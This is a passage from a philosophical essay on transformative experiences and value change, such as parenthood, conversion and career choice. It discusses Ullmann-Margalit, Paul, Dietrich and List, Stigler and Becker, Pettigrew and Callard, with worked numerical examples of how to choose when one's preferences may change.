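Converts feel that there is no other way, and afterwards they condemn the life they left. Ullmann-Margalit suspects that the Apostles were converts, and that Tolstoy was one when he went to live among the peasants. A person can change religion without being a convert in this sense. Heinrich Heine and Gustav Mahler became Christians to remove an obstacle to their careers, which may have been an ordinary decision. People who drift make one modest decision after another and see only later where these were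 leading. Ullmann-Margalit quotes the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who describe people becoming locked into a career or a marriage without ever having definitely decided on it.

The differences depend on how the person sees the situation, so an onlooker may be unable to tell which kind of change it was. The person's own account may also be unreliable. Ullmann-Margalit speculates that people find opting so hard to face that they disguise it, by treating a big decision as a series of small ones or by dwelling on one option until it seems inevitable. For example, a couple who "just stopped being careful" may have drifted into parenthood, or they may have chosen it and preferred not to notice.

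Converts also tend to describe their change as learning, saying that they were wrong before and now see the truth. In the New Testament, scales fall from Saul's eyes after he travels the road to Damascus, but the Stanford Encyclopedia argues that he did more than acquire true beliefs, because his whole way of living changed. A convert's sincere report of a discovery is therefore weak evidence that their values stayed the same.

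### Unchosen and gradual change

Ullmann-Margalit leaves out accidents, deaths in the family and being drafted into a war, because nobody opts for them. Paul's definitions include them, since they don't require the experience to be chosen. The philosophers Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd go further, arguing that people are open to transformation because they are vulnerable and depend on one another, and that many transformations build up slowly.

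Love is a good example of gradual transformation. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a couple who meet, have coffee and later have dinner. No single step transforms either of them, yet after some decades they want different things than they did at the start and see the world differently, in ways neither could have imagined. It is hard to say which experience transformed them. If it was the whole relationship, then an experience can last for half a lifetime, and neither of them chose it as a whole.

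Parenthood may also change people gradually. The blogger jefftk noticed a new disposition towards children only over the months after a birth. M. J. Crockett's 2026 review in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists how sudden or gradual these changes are as an open question. One reason is that researchers can rarely produce a transformative experience in a laboratory. Psychedelic drugs are an exception, and researchers who gave them to volunteers under controlled conditions have recorded both new knowledge and personal change. Others have studied psychedelic or spiritual experiences in the places where people were having them. Crockett thinks that researchers may have to follow people over time to capture lasting changes.

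The review also raises the possibility that people lose their knowledge of what life was like for them before the experience. A parent who says that evenings out before having children were never much fun may have come to realize this, or may have forgotten how much fun they were.

### Three routes to new values

What a person learns from an experience may change their values. For example, a new father sees how completely his baby depends on him and comes to care about the baby for its own sake. If he had always wanted to protect whoever depended on him, he has only learned that the baby is such a person. But if the new concern did not follow from anything he already wanted, his values have changed, as the outgoing person's did after a death.

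A person's values may also change while she learns what an experience is like, but not because of what she learns. As a new mother learns what having a child is like, broken sleep and hormones may be changing what she wants. If so, her values would have changed even if the experience had taught her nothing.

Finally, values can change when the person learns nothing new about what anything is like. This seems to have happened to the solicitor who came to care less about winning and more about the junior staff.

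Paul's definition of personal transformation covers all three, because it specifies a result and not a cause. Her combined concept requires only that one experience have both effects, so the father and the mother have transformative experiences in the full sense, while the solicitor goes through only a personal transformation. Crockett's opening definition is narrower because it requires the new knowledge to be what changes the person. That fits the father and excludes the mother, although the review leaves open whether the knowledge has to come first.

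If a mother's values change because she learns what having a child is like, then someone who gained much of the same knowledge elsewhere, perhaps by bringing up a much younger brother, should already have changed in much the same way, whereas if hormones cause the change, that person need not have changed at all. Showing that the knowledge came before the change would not prove that it caused the change, since a mother could learn what having a child is like in the first week and change for some other reason in the second.

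### Dietrich and List's model

Dietrich and List's formal model of preference change applies to all three routes. They mention a businessman who devotes his life to charity after surviving a plane crash, and someone who gives up racist preferences after becoming close to a neighbour. The businessman presumably knew before the crash that charities help people, but on their account this feature of charitable work began to motivate him only afterwards.

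The model describes each option by its position on several dimensions. At any given time only some of these are "motivationally salient", meaning that they play a part in forming the person's preferences. If S is the set of salient dimensions, the utility of an option x is

u_S(x) = sum of v_j(x_j) over every dimension j in S

where x_j is the option's position on dimension j and v_j(x_j) is the value the person gives to that position. Dimensions outside S add nothing.

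Suppose that the parent's evenings differ in two ways, with these values:

| | Good conversation | Closeness to the child |
|---|---|---|
| **Evening out with friends** | 8 | 1 |
| **Evening at home** | 3 | 9 |

Before the birth, only conversation is salient. The evening out is worth 8 and the evening at home is worth 3, so the parent goes out. After the birth, closeness is salient too. The evening out is now worth 8 + 1 = 9 and the evening at home is worth 3 + 9 = 12, so the parent stays in. The numbers in the table have not changed, and the parent need not have learned anything about either kind of evening.

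Dietrich and List derive the formula from two conditions. The first is that a person is indifferent between options that match on every salient dimension. The second, in its simplest version, is that a newly salient dimension can change the ranking of two options only if they differ on it. When at least three dimensions can motivate the person, preferences that satisfy both conditions always fit a sum of this kind.

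The second condition gives the model some predictive content. If closeness to the child has become salient, the parent's ranking of two jobs should shift when one of them involves weeks of travel. Their ranking of two restaurants equally far from the child should stay the same. Someone could still explain away any result by inventing another salient property. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from*, reply that a full test needs hypotheses about which situations make which properties salient, and that other sciences need auxiliary assumptions of the same kind.

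That later paper also identifies something that stays constant, which Dietrich and List call a weighing relation. This is a ranking of combinations of properties, and it determines a person's preferences once it is clear which properties are salient. For example, a person who has had gallstones may start choosing food for its healthiness and stop caring how rich it tastes. The illness changes which properties are salient to them, but not their weighing relation.

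This makes the model simple but also limits it, because a property either counts or doesn't. Many parents cared a little about children beforehand and care a great deal now. To represent this change, we have to either alter the weighing relation, which is fixed in the model, or divide "closeness" into finer properties, only some of which counted before. The second option is often natural. For example, someone may always have enjoyed the company of children, and now also be moved by the fact that a particular child is theirs.

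Learning can produce the same reversal. Suppose closeness was salient all along, but the parent expected an evening at home to be worth only 2 in that respect. They would then have compared 8 + 1 = 9 with 3 + 2 = 5 and gone out. After learning that the closeness of an evening at home is worth 9, they would compare 8 + 1 = 9 with 3 + 9 = 12 and stay in. As with the university applicant's blank form, the choices are the same whether closeness became salient or the parent learned its value.

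Dietrich and List leave open what makes a property salient, but they mention attention, awareness, emotional response and "qualitative understanding". If a property begins to motivate a person once they understand what it is like, then that understanding has caused the change, as it did with the father. The mother's hormones might work through emotional response, and the solicitor's attention may simply have shifted from the verdicts to the trainees.

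### Evidence from police recruits, students and migrants

If a new setting changes people's values, those values should move towards what the setting rewards. But people also choose settings that suit them. Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by following three groups over time in *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*. The recruits and students in the first two groups rated how important items such as authority were as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance").

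The first group was 39 trainees in an English police force, who answered in the second week of training and again nine months later, after they had worked alongside experienced officers. The researchers compared them with 912 people of the same ages from a representative British survey. In the second week, the trainees already valued conformity and power more than the public did, and independence of thought less. Nine months later, these three values had not shifted significantly. If anything, the trainees had moved slightly closer to the public.

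The second study followed 131 psychology students and 65 business students through three years of university. The psychology students began with more concern for other people's welfare and less for power than the business students, and the gap did not widen significantly. A separate sample of 107 prospective students showed the same differences eight to eleven months before their courses were due to start. The one hint of change within the groups was that psychology students who were considering a career in management by their third year had come to value power more. The researchers could not tell whether the career plans had caused this change or resulted from it.

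The third group were Polish migrants to Britain, whom the researchers followed for about a year and a half after they arrived. Their values also fitted the new setting early on, but there was clearer evidence of a further shift towards it. Bardi and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of each group's life had changed. The recruits mostly kept their homes and friends, and could use their spare time to pursue values that did not suit police work. The migrants had a new language, new acquaintances and new public services as well as new jobs.

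A sample of 39 is large enough to reveal a moderate shift but could easily miss a small one. Individuals can also change without the average changing. The correlation between the trainees' early and later ratings of security was only 0.12, so those who valued it highly at the start were hardly more likely than others to do so nine months later. The researchers suggest that because police work protects the public but endangers the officer, it may have led some trainees to value security more and others to value it less.

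These findings make the solicitor's change of heart look less typical, since a familiar job with slowly changing colleagues alters much less of life than migration does. Parenthood may be closer to migration, because it changes people's nights, their homes and whom they see. The results also suggest caution about comparing parents with childless people. People who choose to have children may have valued family life more to begin with, just as the recruits already valued conformity, and a simple comparison would make that earlier difference look like an effect of the birth.

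People can also rate a value differently without changing their fundamental preferences. Bardi and colleagues mention another study, in which migrants came to value security more, and attribute this to their feeling less secure after the move. Those migrants may have wanted safety just as much before, and then learned that they could no longer take it for granted.

### Whether a changed person is a different person

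Ullmann-Margalit says that someone who opts comes out "a different person". Some philosophers take this literally. In their view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the replacement model, the person who chose ceases to exist and someone else takes their place. In Derek Parfit's example, a young Russian socialist sees his own future this way and asks his wife to regard him as gone if he ever loses his ideals.

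Many people talk like this about friends who have changed, and psychologists have studied which changes prompt it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols found in 2014 that people treat moral character and personality as most central to who someone is. Molouki and colleagues found support for this in 2020, and also found that people see a change as more drastic if it affects a trait they think shapes much of the rest of a person's life. For example, a philosopher who sees philosophy as the source of most of what they do would regard losing it as a drastic change.

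People in that research also judged unwelcome changes to be more drastic than welcome ones. According to the encyclopedia, this is because people expect their future selves to improve, so a change for the worse does not fit their picture of themselves. The judgements are therefore a poor measure of how much someone has changed. Old friends who miss the parent at parties may say the parent has become a different person, while the parent's mother, who always hoped for grandchildren, may see the same change as the parent finally becoming who they really are.

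Paul offers a different reason for thinking of the later self as someone else. On her view, people cannot take up the first-person perspective of a future self who differs too much from them. Someone without children can picture themselves, with their present preferences, holding a baby, but that is how people imagine a stranger's situation. However, people also find it hard to take up the perspective of their distant future selves when they expect no dramatic change. A thirty-year-old may be unable to imagine being eighty from the inside, but few people would conclude that the eighty-year-old will be someone else.

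It is better to separate two questions that the phrase "a different person" combines. Crone (2020) distinguishes identity in the sense of a core personality from numerical identity, which concerns whether there is one individual or two. Ullmann-Margalit seems to have had the first in mind, since she writes in a note to *Big Decisions* that she prefers to speak of "personality identity". Her account of opting would also make little sense if opting replaced one person with another, because the physicist can be haunted by the concerts only as the same person who might have given them.

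Chan (2019), in *Transformed By Faith*, makes a similar distinction. A person may be the same human being before and after a transformation but have a different practical identity, which consists of the things that a personal transformation changes, including core preferences, life goals and the continuity of the first-person perspective. Chan thinks that practical identity is also what matters for self-interest. She applies this to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a sceptic should try to believe in God because the reward for believing is infinite happiness. If faith would transform the sceptic's practical identity, she argues, the happiness would not benefit the sceptic in the sense that self-interest requires, so the wager gives them no self-interested reason to try to believe.

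Chan is right that a transformed person can be the same human being, and her distinction explains why the parent still owes money on a car bought last year that they no longer want to drive. Her claim about self-interest is harder to accept in full. It is most plausible for goods that only the later self could appreciate, such as a believer's joy in worship, which may mean nothing to the sceptic. It is much less plausible for pain, since someone certain that giving birth would transform them would still want, for their own sake, pain relief for the hours afterwards.

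## Whether a change of values can be redescribed as learning

Some economists and philosophers think that a person's values never really change. In their view, old friends who call the parent a different person are wrong to assume that the parent's values have changed. The parent still wants what they always wanted, and has either found a new way to get it or formed a better idea of what is worth wanting. If they are right, the parent's sister can disregard the old instruction about the yearly trip without siding with the parent's later self against the earlier one.

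### Stable tastes

The boldest version of this view comes from economics. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose that people's tastes stay the same over time and hardly differ from one person to another. The title means "there is no disputing about tastes", and they compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which nobody argues about because they will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They think an economist who explains someone's behaviour by a change of taste has given up too early and should keep looking for a change in the person's income or the prices they face.

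The proposal relies on a broad idea of cost. For Stigler and Becker, people want concert tickets only as a means to "commodities" such as the appreciation of music, which they produce themselves out of goods, time and skill. A practised listener gets more appreciation out of an hour of Bach than a beginner does, because earlier listening has built up what Stigler and Becker call "consumption capital". Suppose that a unit of appreciation is always worth 2 to someone, and an evening of cards is always worth 6. As a beginner, they get one unit from a concert, worth 2, so they play cards. Ten years later they get five units, worth 10, so they go to the concert. They value each unit of appreciation exactly as much as before, although their friends would say they had acquired a taste for music.

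Stigler and Becker explain heroin addiction in a similar way. They treat euphoria as a commodity that the user produces with heroin. Each bout of euphoria leaves the user less able to produce it later, so the same amount takes more heroin. If the user's demand for euphoria hardly falls as its cost rises, they will take more and more heroin and get less and less euphoria, with no change in taste.

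The parent's evenings fit this pattern too. Suppose the parent always wanted closeness to other people. Months of nights with the baby have made them good at reading its moods, so an evening at home now gives them more closeness than it would have at first. On this account, the parent wasn't mistaken before the birth to expect little closeness from an evening with a small child, because it would have given them little then. They have since learned that such evenings give them closeness, but this became true only recently.

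Stigler and Becker accept that nobody can directly prove their thesis. They defend it by what it explains, and claim that no other approach is as general or powerful. Strohmaier and Messerli answer that a model in which tastes can change is more general, since it includes constant tastes as a special case. A model with constant tastes might still be simpler, but Stigler and Becker's account of heroin needs an unobserved commodity, a stock of capacity to produce it and a particular kind of demand. Strohmaier and Messerli quote the philosopher Richard Bradley's complaint that such assumptions may be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace. Dietrich and List, whose own model lets a consideration start to motivate someone, object to the general strategy. They argue that a theorist can always make a reversal of preference look like a response to new information by describing the options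 in enough detail, but the person must then have beliefs and preferences about all those details, which is psychologically implausible.

Strohmaier and Messerli also argue from biology. Preferences are states of the brain and heroin interferes with the brain, so it would be surprising if heroin left every fundamental preference unchanged. They expect pregnancy to have similar effects. This makes value change likely, but it doesn't establish whether values changed in any particular case. A defender of stable tastes can agree that hormones changed a mother's brain, but say that they changed how much pleasure a baby gives her, not how much she cares about pleasure.

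### When only the means change

Pettigrew discusses a related philosophical view, which he calls the Unchanging Utility Solution, on which a person's values stay the same and only what satisfies them changes. He thinks it is right about some cases. Suppose you prefer lemon sorbet to dark chocolate ice cream on Mondays, but prefer the chocolate on Fridays. On Monday, a friend offers to bring you one or the other on Friday. You should obviously ask for the chocolate, because you value the pleasure of eating all week and the chocolate will give you more of it on Friday. Similarly, if £10 is worth more than $10 on Monday and less on Friday, you will prefer the pounds on Monday and the dollars on Friday, but only because you want purchasing power on both days.

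Pettigrew's brother hated broccoli. When Pettigrew told him that he might learn to like it, his brother asked why he would want to, since he would then end up eating it, and he hated it. The joke works because he is judging whether he would enjoy broccoli in the future by his present tastes. Someone who refuses to have a child only because they wouldn't now enjoy spending their evenings with a toddler may be seriously making the same mistake.

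The solution is harder to apply to people who care about more than enjoyment. Pettigrew's example is Aneri, who is choosing between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction. The conservation job would suit her fairly well, while police work leaves very little room for self-direction and would frustrate her as she is now. But she expects that the police would teach her to value conformity much more, and that police work would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now. (The real trainees whom Bardi and colleagues followed hardly changed on average, so Aneri may be unusual, but Pettigrew needs only a possible case.)

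The ice cream eater values pleasure the whole time, but it isn't obvious what Aneri would value throughout such a career. Pettigrew's best suggestion is that she always values getting what she prefers or endorses at the time. She would then find the utility of a whole life by adding up how well each moment satisfies the preferences she has at that moment.

Pettigrew thinks this is fair to all of Aneri's selves but makes it too easy to change one's values. If conservation would satisfy her present values at 6 a year and police work would satisfy her later values at 7, she must join the police, however far her values would have to move. By the same reasoning, she should take a job that would make her cruel if it would satisfy her cruel values well enough. Pettigrew asks what it would mean to value something if you were happy to give it up whenever other values would be easier to satisfy.

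Pettigrew's other objection is about Chinara, who is thinking of writing a novel. While she is writing, she will badly want to have written one, but she places little value on half-finished novels and won't much like the work. Other writers have told her that once the book is done, she will stop caring about having written it. She therefore never gets something she wants while she still wants it, so on the Unchanging Utility Solution, the whole project is worthless. Pettigrew thinks it must be rational for her to write the book, since she would be spending her days working towards what she values most. A defender could let Chinara's self at each moment judge her whole life, not just that moment, so that her years of wanting the book would count in its favour. Pettigrew doesn't object to this version, but it accepts that her values change, and she still has to combine them.

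The suggestion also gets Aneri's reasons backwards. She may value conformity because she thinks people can rely on a team whose members follow the rules. Her reason isn't that conformity would satisfy her preference for it. A general preference for getting whatever she prefers can't help her choose a job until she has other preferences, and those are the ones that change.

### Later values as evidence

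Another way to treat the parent's change as learning is to treat values as opinions. Pettigrew calls this the One True Utility Solution and its supporters objectivists. Objectivists think that each outcome has a correct value, and that a person's utility for an outcome is their best estimate of that value. The estimate is an average of the possible values, weighted by the person's credence in each.

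New parents often talk like objectivists, for example when they say that holding their baby taught them how important family is. If they are right, their new preference is derived, because they always wanted what was really valuable and have changed their minds about what that is.

An objectivist who can foresee their later opinions has a reason to take them into account now, since those opinions may be better informed. Under the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, your credence in a claim should be the average of the credences you might have in it later, weighted by how likely you think each is. For example, if you are sure that tomorrow you will be either 60% or 70% confident of rain on Saturday, and you think the two are equally likely, you should be 65% confident today.

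Pettigrew applies the principle to Effie, who is 20 and indifferent about joining the army. She knows that by 30 she will feel strongly about it, but not in which direction. As an objectivist, she gives a credence of 0.5 to an army career being worth 9 and 0.5 to its being worth 1. Her utility for it is therefore 5, the same as for civilian life. At 30 she will have a credence of 0.9 in one of the two values, so her utility for the army will be either

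0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2

or

0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8

She thinks these are equally likely, and their average is 5, which is her utility now. She gets the same answer whether she uses her present values or the ones she expects to have. Pettigrew proves that this holds for anyone who satisfies the Reflection Principle, provided they treat what is valuable and what will happen as independent questions.

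However, Pettigrew rejects the principle, because later opinions are not always better. Someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes they will be almost certain they are floating in outer space, but that gives them no reason to believe it now. Pettigrew thinks his character Fernando is in a similar position. Fernando can commit a tenth of his pension to charity and would like to, but he knows that by the time he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. If he thinks this later opinion will result from irrational drift, he can ignore it.

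An objectivist could restrict the principle to later opinions that are rational and rationally reached. Pettigrew's counterexample is Franklin, who now prefers health charities to educational ones and knows that he will have the opposite preference at retirement. He thinks that both preferences, and the way he will move from one to the other, are reasonable. Under the restricted principle, he should still prefer educational charities already, which seems wrong. The same problem can arise with ordinary beliefs. Suppose the evidence allows any credence from 0.44 to 0.47 that the stock market will crash. Someone whose credence is 0.45, and who knows that it will drift to 0.46 in the next two hours without their learning anything, makes no mistake by staying at 0.45 for now.

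Objectivists can give up the Reflection Principle and keep their view. They can treat a later self's opinion as they would a colleague's, as evidence to weigh according to how reliable that person is. Pettigrew borrows a case from Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec in which ten people with the same evidence judge a series of claims. On each claim, nine of them agree and are right, and which person is the odd one out changes unpredictably. You have judged a claim to be true, so you are 90% confident in it. If you then ask one of the others at random and they disagree, you should drop to 50%, because you and they are now equally likely to be the odd one out.

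Pettigrew rejects objectivism mainly because it requires too many facts about value. He accepts that the destruction of the world is objectively worse than a scratch on his finger. But if objectivism is true, there must also be a correct answer to whether self-direction is better than conformity, or physics better than playing in a band, and by exactly how much. It is hard to believe that there are such answers.

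There may still be enough of them to make some changes of value a kind of learning. In Pettigrew's published book, Fernando will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, reverses the case. Her Fernanda wants the portraits now and knows that at retirement she will prefer to give to charity. Burri thinks it is at least reasonable for Fernanda to give more weight to her later values because they are morally better. If they are, coming to hold them looks a lot like finding something out. This is harder to say about the parent's evenings. If parents had discovered that an evening with a child is simply better than a Saturday night out, they should think their childless friends are making a mistake by going out, and most parents don't think that.

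### Aspiration

The philosopher Agnes Callard describes people who are trying to acquire a value they can't yet fully appreciate. Her standard example is a student who takes a class in order to come to love classical music. The student suspects the music is worth loving, because a few passages have moved her and people she trusts are devoted to it, but most of the time she is bored. Callard calls this aspiration, the gradual, rational process of coming to value something new for its own sake.

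In Minds Almost Meeting's *Aspiration*, a recorded conversation with the economist Robin Hanson, Callard contrasts this with what she calls self-cultivation. Someone who tries to enjoy exercise to be healthy is only looking for a better way to serve a value they already have. The student would be doing the same if she wanted to love music only to impress people, and a friend could suggest easier ways to impress them. But if she wants to value music, a friend could not suggest a substitute, because nothing else would give her what she wants.

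Aspiration seems to raise a dilemma, which Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If the student's love of music follows from values she had before, she has only worked out what she was already committed to, and nothing about her values is new. If it doesn't follow from them, her love of music is new, but it seems to be something that happened to her rather than something she did.

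Callard answers that the later self sets the standard. The student is trying to see music as a person who loves it does, and whether she succeeds depends on what that person would hear. Her present desires cause her to go to class, so the future doesn't have to cause the past, but we can't say whether she is getting it right without referring to a listener who doesn't exist yet. Callard calls her reasons proleptic, meaning that they anticipate something. The student can see one side of them now, such as her admiration for a teacher, but she will fully see the other only when she has come to love music.

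The student's change fits neither category neatly. It resembles learning because she pays attention, makes mistakes and corrects them, and Callard calls it value-learning. But it isn't only learning, because she ends up wanting music for its own sake, which is a new fundamental preference. It also isn't much like a change caused by hormones or a blow to the head, since she worked for it and had reasons at each step. Stigler and Becker would describe her as someone who always wanted musical appreciation and has become more efficient at producing it. Their description leaves out that she began with only a dim idea of what she was trying to produce.

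Hanson is not convinced that people's values change in such cases, because they may only be learning what their values already were. He imagines believing that he hates mushrooms, then liking a lasagne that turns out to contain a few, then liking a mushroom sauce, and finally having to admit that he likes mushrooms. He would have liked them twelve years earlier if he had tried them. In the same way, a visitor who falls in love with Paris may only be finding out that they are the sort of person who likes Paris.

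Callard replies that one could say the same about mathematics. Someone who works out that the diagonal of a square is the side of a square twice the area could claim to have discovered that they were always the sort of person who thought so. But they have learned something they didn't know before. She grants that people sometimes discover values they already had, perhaps in therapy, just as they sometimes remember mathematics they had forgotten. Acquiring a new value is different, and usually requires contact with the thing valued.

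Hanson is probably right about mushrooms, because he would have liked them as soon as he gave them a fair try. But the music student wouldn't have loved a late Beethoven quartet at the first hearing. She could only come to love it after years of listening, and being able to acquire a value is different from already having it. Otherwise, a gentle person who would turn brutal after ten years in a brutal army would already value brutality. Hanson also doubts that the difference matters much, since people would live much the same way whichever description was true. But it would matter to the parent's sister, and it can affect what a person is willing to try.

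Some changes in what parents value may be aspiration. A father who is bored by the hundredth reading of a picture book may keep trying to see what his daughter sees in it, and eventually succeed. If he instead wakes up one morning caring about everything she does, he has a new value but hasn't aspired to it.

### A trial evening

Suppose someone is about to become a parent, and an evening with friends is worth 6 to them now and will still be worth 6 after the birth. If the birth will only teach them something, they don't yet know what an evening with their child is worth to them. They have a credence of 0.25 that it is worth 9 and 0.75 that it is worth 1, so its expected value is 3. If the birth will instead change their values, an evening with the child is worth 3 to them now and will be worth 9 later. Suppose that in both cases an evening with the child does turn out to be worth 9.

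| | The parent learns | The parent's values change |
|---|---|---|
| **Evening with the child, judged before the birth** | 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 1 = 3 | 3 |
| **Choice before the birth** | Friends, at 6 | Friends, at 6 |
| **Evening with the child, judged after the birth** | 9 | 9 |
| **Choice after the birth** | The child | The child |

Their choices before and after the birth are the same in both cases. But suppose they could spend one evening with their future child and then decide whether to go on or return to their old life.

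A learner would find out what the evenings are worth. There is a one-in-four chance that they would discover a 9 and go on, and otherwise they would return to their friends. On average, each later evening would be worth

0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 6 = 6.75

which is 0.75 more than an evening with friends. The trial evening itself costs the learner 3, since they expect 3 from it instead of 6, so they expect to have made this up after four more evenings.

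Now suppose that the trial would change the person's values, and that they judge it by their present utilities. They expect that afterwards they will be free to return to their old life but will no longer want to, and will keep choosing evenings with the child instead. By their present utilities, each of those evenings is worth 3 and an evening with friends is worth 6, so they expect to lose 3 an evening.

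We could therefore ask people whether they would accept such a trial if they would lose nothing on the first evening. A learner has no reason to refuse, because at worst they go back to their friends. Someone who refuses seems to be protecting their present values. But someone who expects their values to change may also accept. If they go by their later utilities, they expect to gain 9 − 6 = 3 an evening, which makes the trial even more attractive to them than to the learner.

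Refusing an experience doesn't prove that someone is protecting their values either. Many people would turn down a free dose of heroin even though they are sure they would enjoy it. They may be protecting their values, but Stigler and Becker point out that a person with constant tastes might also never use heroin, because they foresee its effect on their later supply of euphoria.

A further problem with real trials is that the longer they last, the harder it is to say that they only provided information. An evening with a niece is too short to change anybody's values, but it doesn't teach people much about having a child of their own. Six months of fostering would teach them far more, but might also change what they want. Even a perfect trial would only show what the person expects of themselves beforehand. They might accept it in order to learn and still be changed by it.

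### Other ways to tell them apart

The learner values an evening with the child at 3 because that is the average of the values they think they might discover. They can't be sure they will find it worth 9, because then they should already value it at 9. The person whose values will change can be sure they will later find it worth 9 and still value it at 3 now. So we could ask actual prospective parents how they expect to feel about these evenings in a year's time, and compare the answer with how they feel about them now. Ullmann-Margalit's acquaintance, who put off having children for fear of becoming boring, seems to have foreseen his change clearly and disliked it all the same. If so, learning alone doesn't explain his change well.

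However, some people foresee a reversal because they haven't thought through what they already know. A reluctant swimmer may know that they always enjoy the water once they are in it, and still rate the swim low from the changing room. And someone whose forecasts do average out to their present utility may not be learning. Effie's forecasts average out this way, but someone who rejects objectivism could accept the same numbers and say that her values will simply change in one of two directions.

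People's own words may not show whether they have learned something or changed their values. We might expect someone who has learned something to say "I was wrong", and someone whose values have changed to say "I was different". But a parent who says "I was wrong" may mean wrong about what evenings with a child are like, or wrong about what matters in life. An objectivist would call the second a discovery too, while anyone else might call it a change of values. "I was different" is no clearer, since the ice cream eater can say on Friday that they were different on Monday, although they have valued the same pleasure all week. It helps to ask what exactly the person was wrong about. A parent who answers that they had thought small children were dull has at least named a belief, though they may not have held it at the time.

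It might be better to ask whether the parent could persuade their earlier self. If the parent only learned something, then telling the person they were before the birth what they now know should change that person's mind, by that person's own standards. The winning lottery ticket meets this condition, because anyone who wants to win will take it once they are told it is the winning one. But if the parent reports that the baby laughs whenever somebody sneezes, and the earlier self believes this and still prefers going to the pub, the two seem to want different things.

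But the earlier self may be unmoved because the parent can't tell them the part that matters. No description could have told Paul's traveller how good durian tastes, even though trying it only taught them something and didn't change their values. Persuading the earlier self wouldn't settle the question either. A vivid enough account of a newborn might shock someone into wanting something different, as the letter about a death did. They would then agree with the parent because the account had changed their values.

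Callard's student would also fail this test, although she is learning in Callard's sense. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard argues that the student couldn't arrive at her reasons by reasoning correctly from the desires she has now. If her future self explained what is so good about the late quartets, the student would understand the words and perhaps half believe them, but she would still have to go to the class.

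## How to choose when one's values may change

A person could know every fact about two possible lives, including how each would affect their values, and still not know which to choose. Pettigrew's Aneri, for example, is choosing between the police and conservation. Suppose she values a conservation career at 7 and would still do so if she chose it. She now values a police career at 4, but joining the police would change her values, and she would then value it at 8.

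| | Value to Aneri now | Value to Aneri once she is living it |
|---|---|---|
| **Police** | 4 | 8 |
| **Conservation** | 7 | 7 |

Aneri is certain about all of this, so the expected utility of each career is just its utility. But expected utility theory requires a single utility for each career, and she has two for the police. She should choose conservation if she goes by the left-hand column, and the police if she goes by the right-hand one. Talking to serving officers might help her estimate the 8, but she still wouldn't know which column to use.

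The question is what would be good for Aneri, not what would be morally best. Pettigrew (2022) makes the same distinction about parenthood in *Nudging for changing selves*, asking whether having a child would be good for the parent.

### Going by present values

Aneri could use only the left-hand column. People usually read the standard theory this way, which the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs defends against the charge that transformative experiences require a new theory.

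Aneri can choose by her present values and still care about her later self. She may want now to be content in ten years, much as she wants her sister to be content, and her 4 for the police may already include that concern. Sarah Moss raised this point against Pettigrew. If Aneri's present utilities cover everything she values now, including how much she wants to consider her later values, there seems to be nothing left for those later values to add.

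Pettigrew replies that this would be right if utilities only summarized how someone ranks their options. But he thinks they are real states of mind, and he distinguishes a person's "local" utilities, which record how much they value things at a particular time, from the utilities they should use to make a decision. Aneri's liking for self-direction belongs to her local utilities. This leaves open how far she should defer to a later self who won't share it.

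A defender of the standard theory can fairly say that it was never meant to settle how much Aneri's later values should count, just as it doesn't settle how much she should care about her sister. That defense protects the theory from refutation, but it doesn't give Aneri the answer she wants.

Someone who gave no weight to her future values would sometimes choose badly. In an early blog post, *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*, Pettigrew imagines someone who loves Disney water parks and could pay £100 to join a twenty-year waiting list for a new one, but knows they will have lost interest by then. They should obviously keep the £100. In a second case, the same person can choose now what their country's immigration policy will be in twenty years, and expects to have drifted from liberal to illiberal views by then. Pettigrew thinks they should choose the liberal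 policy, because they now regard their later opinion as wrong and not just different. In a third case, someone must decide now whether to give up a friendship in twenty years for a dream job abroad. They currently prefer the job but will prefer the friendship by then, and it seems that both preferences should count.

The post explains these verdicts by dividing a person's values into three kinds. For views about what is objectively good, only the person's present views count. The value of a passing experience, such as a water slide, depends on how the person will feel about it at the time. The value of having certain things in one's life, such as a friendship, depends on how the person sees it now and at every later time. The utility of an outcome is the sum of all three. On this account, Aneri has to ask what kind of value self-direction is for her. If she thinks that a life of following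 orders is objectively worse, only her present view counts. If orders merely irritate her, and would stop irritating her after a year in uniform, her present irritation matters much less. Many people would find it hard to say which is true of them.

Someone who always chooses by their present values gives priority to a different self each time they choose. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes a person who wants to spend five minutes on social media but would rather not log on at all than stay for half an hour. They know that once they log on, they will want to stay for half an hour. If they do whatever they most want at each moment, they will log on and stay, which is the outcome they like least both beforehand and afterwards. They can avoid this by predicting their own behaviour and not logging on, or by installing an app that will log them off.

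In that example it seems right to favour the earlier preference, because the later one lasts only while the person is online. Aneri's new values, however, would last for decades. Pettigrew observes that people are less inclined to favour earlier preferences when the new ones are lasting and come from a profound change in someone's life.

### Preferences about preferences

One view is that a person who expects their values to change should choose according to their higher-order preferences, which are their preferences about which preferences to have. Pettigrew finds something like this view in Ullmann-Margalit. He describes someone who would prefer to stay childless but wishes they were the sort of person who preferred being a parent. He also describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value frivolity a little more. Giang knows that if he spends more time with his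 friend Gail, who seems to him to have the balance right, his preferences will move towards hers. On this view, the first person should have a child and Giang should see more of Gail.

This is good advice for Giang, but it doesn't help Aneri if she now wants to keep valuing self-direction and would be glad to value conformity once she was a police officer. *Effective altruism and transformative experience* (2021) notes that a person's higher-order preferences can also differ before and after an experience. Aneri would then need a way to choose between two sets of higher-order preferences. She could ask which set she would prefer to have, but that preference might change as well.

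It is also unclear why higher-order preferences should take priority. Pettigrew imagines someone who enjoys reality television, wishes they preferred Handel, and dislikes themselves for the snobbery of that wish. They could resolve the conflict either by learning to love Handel or by dropping the wish and enjoying their programmes.

### Judging each life from within

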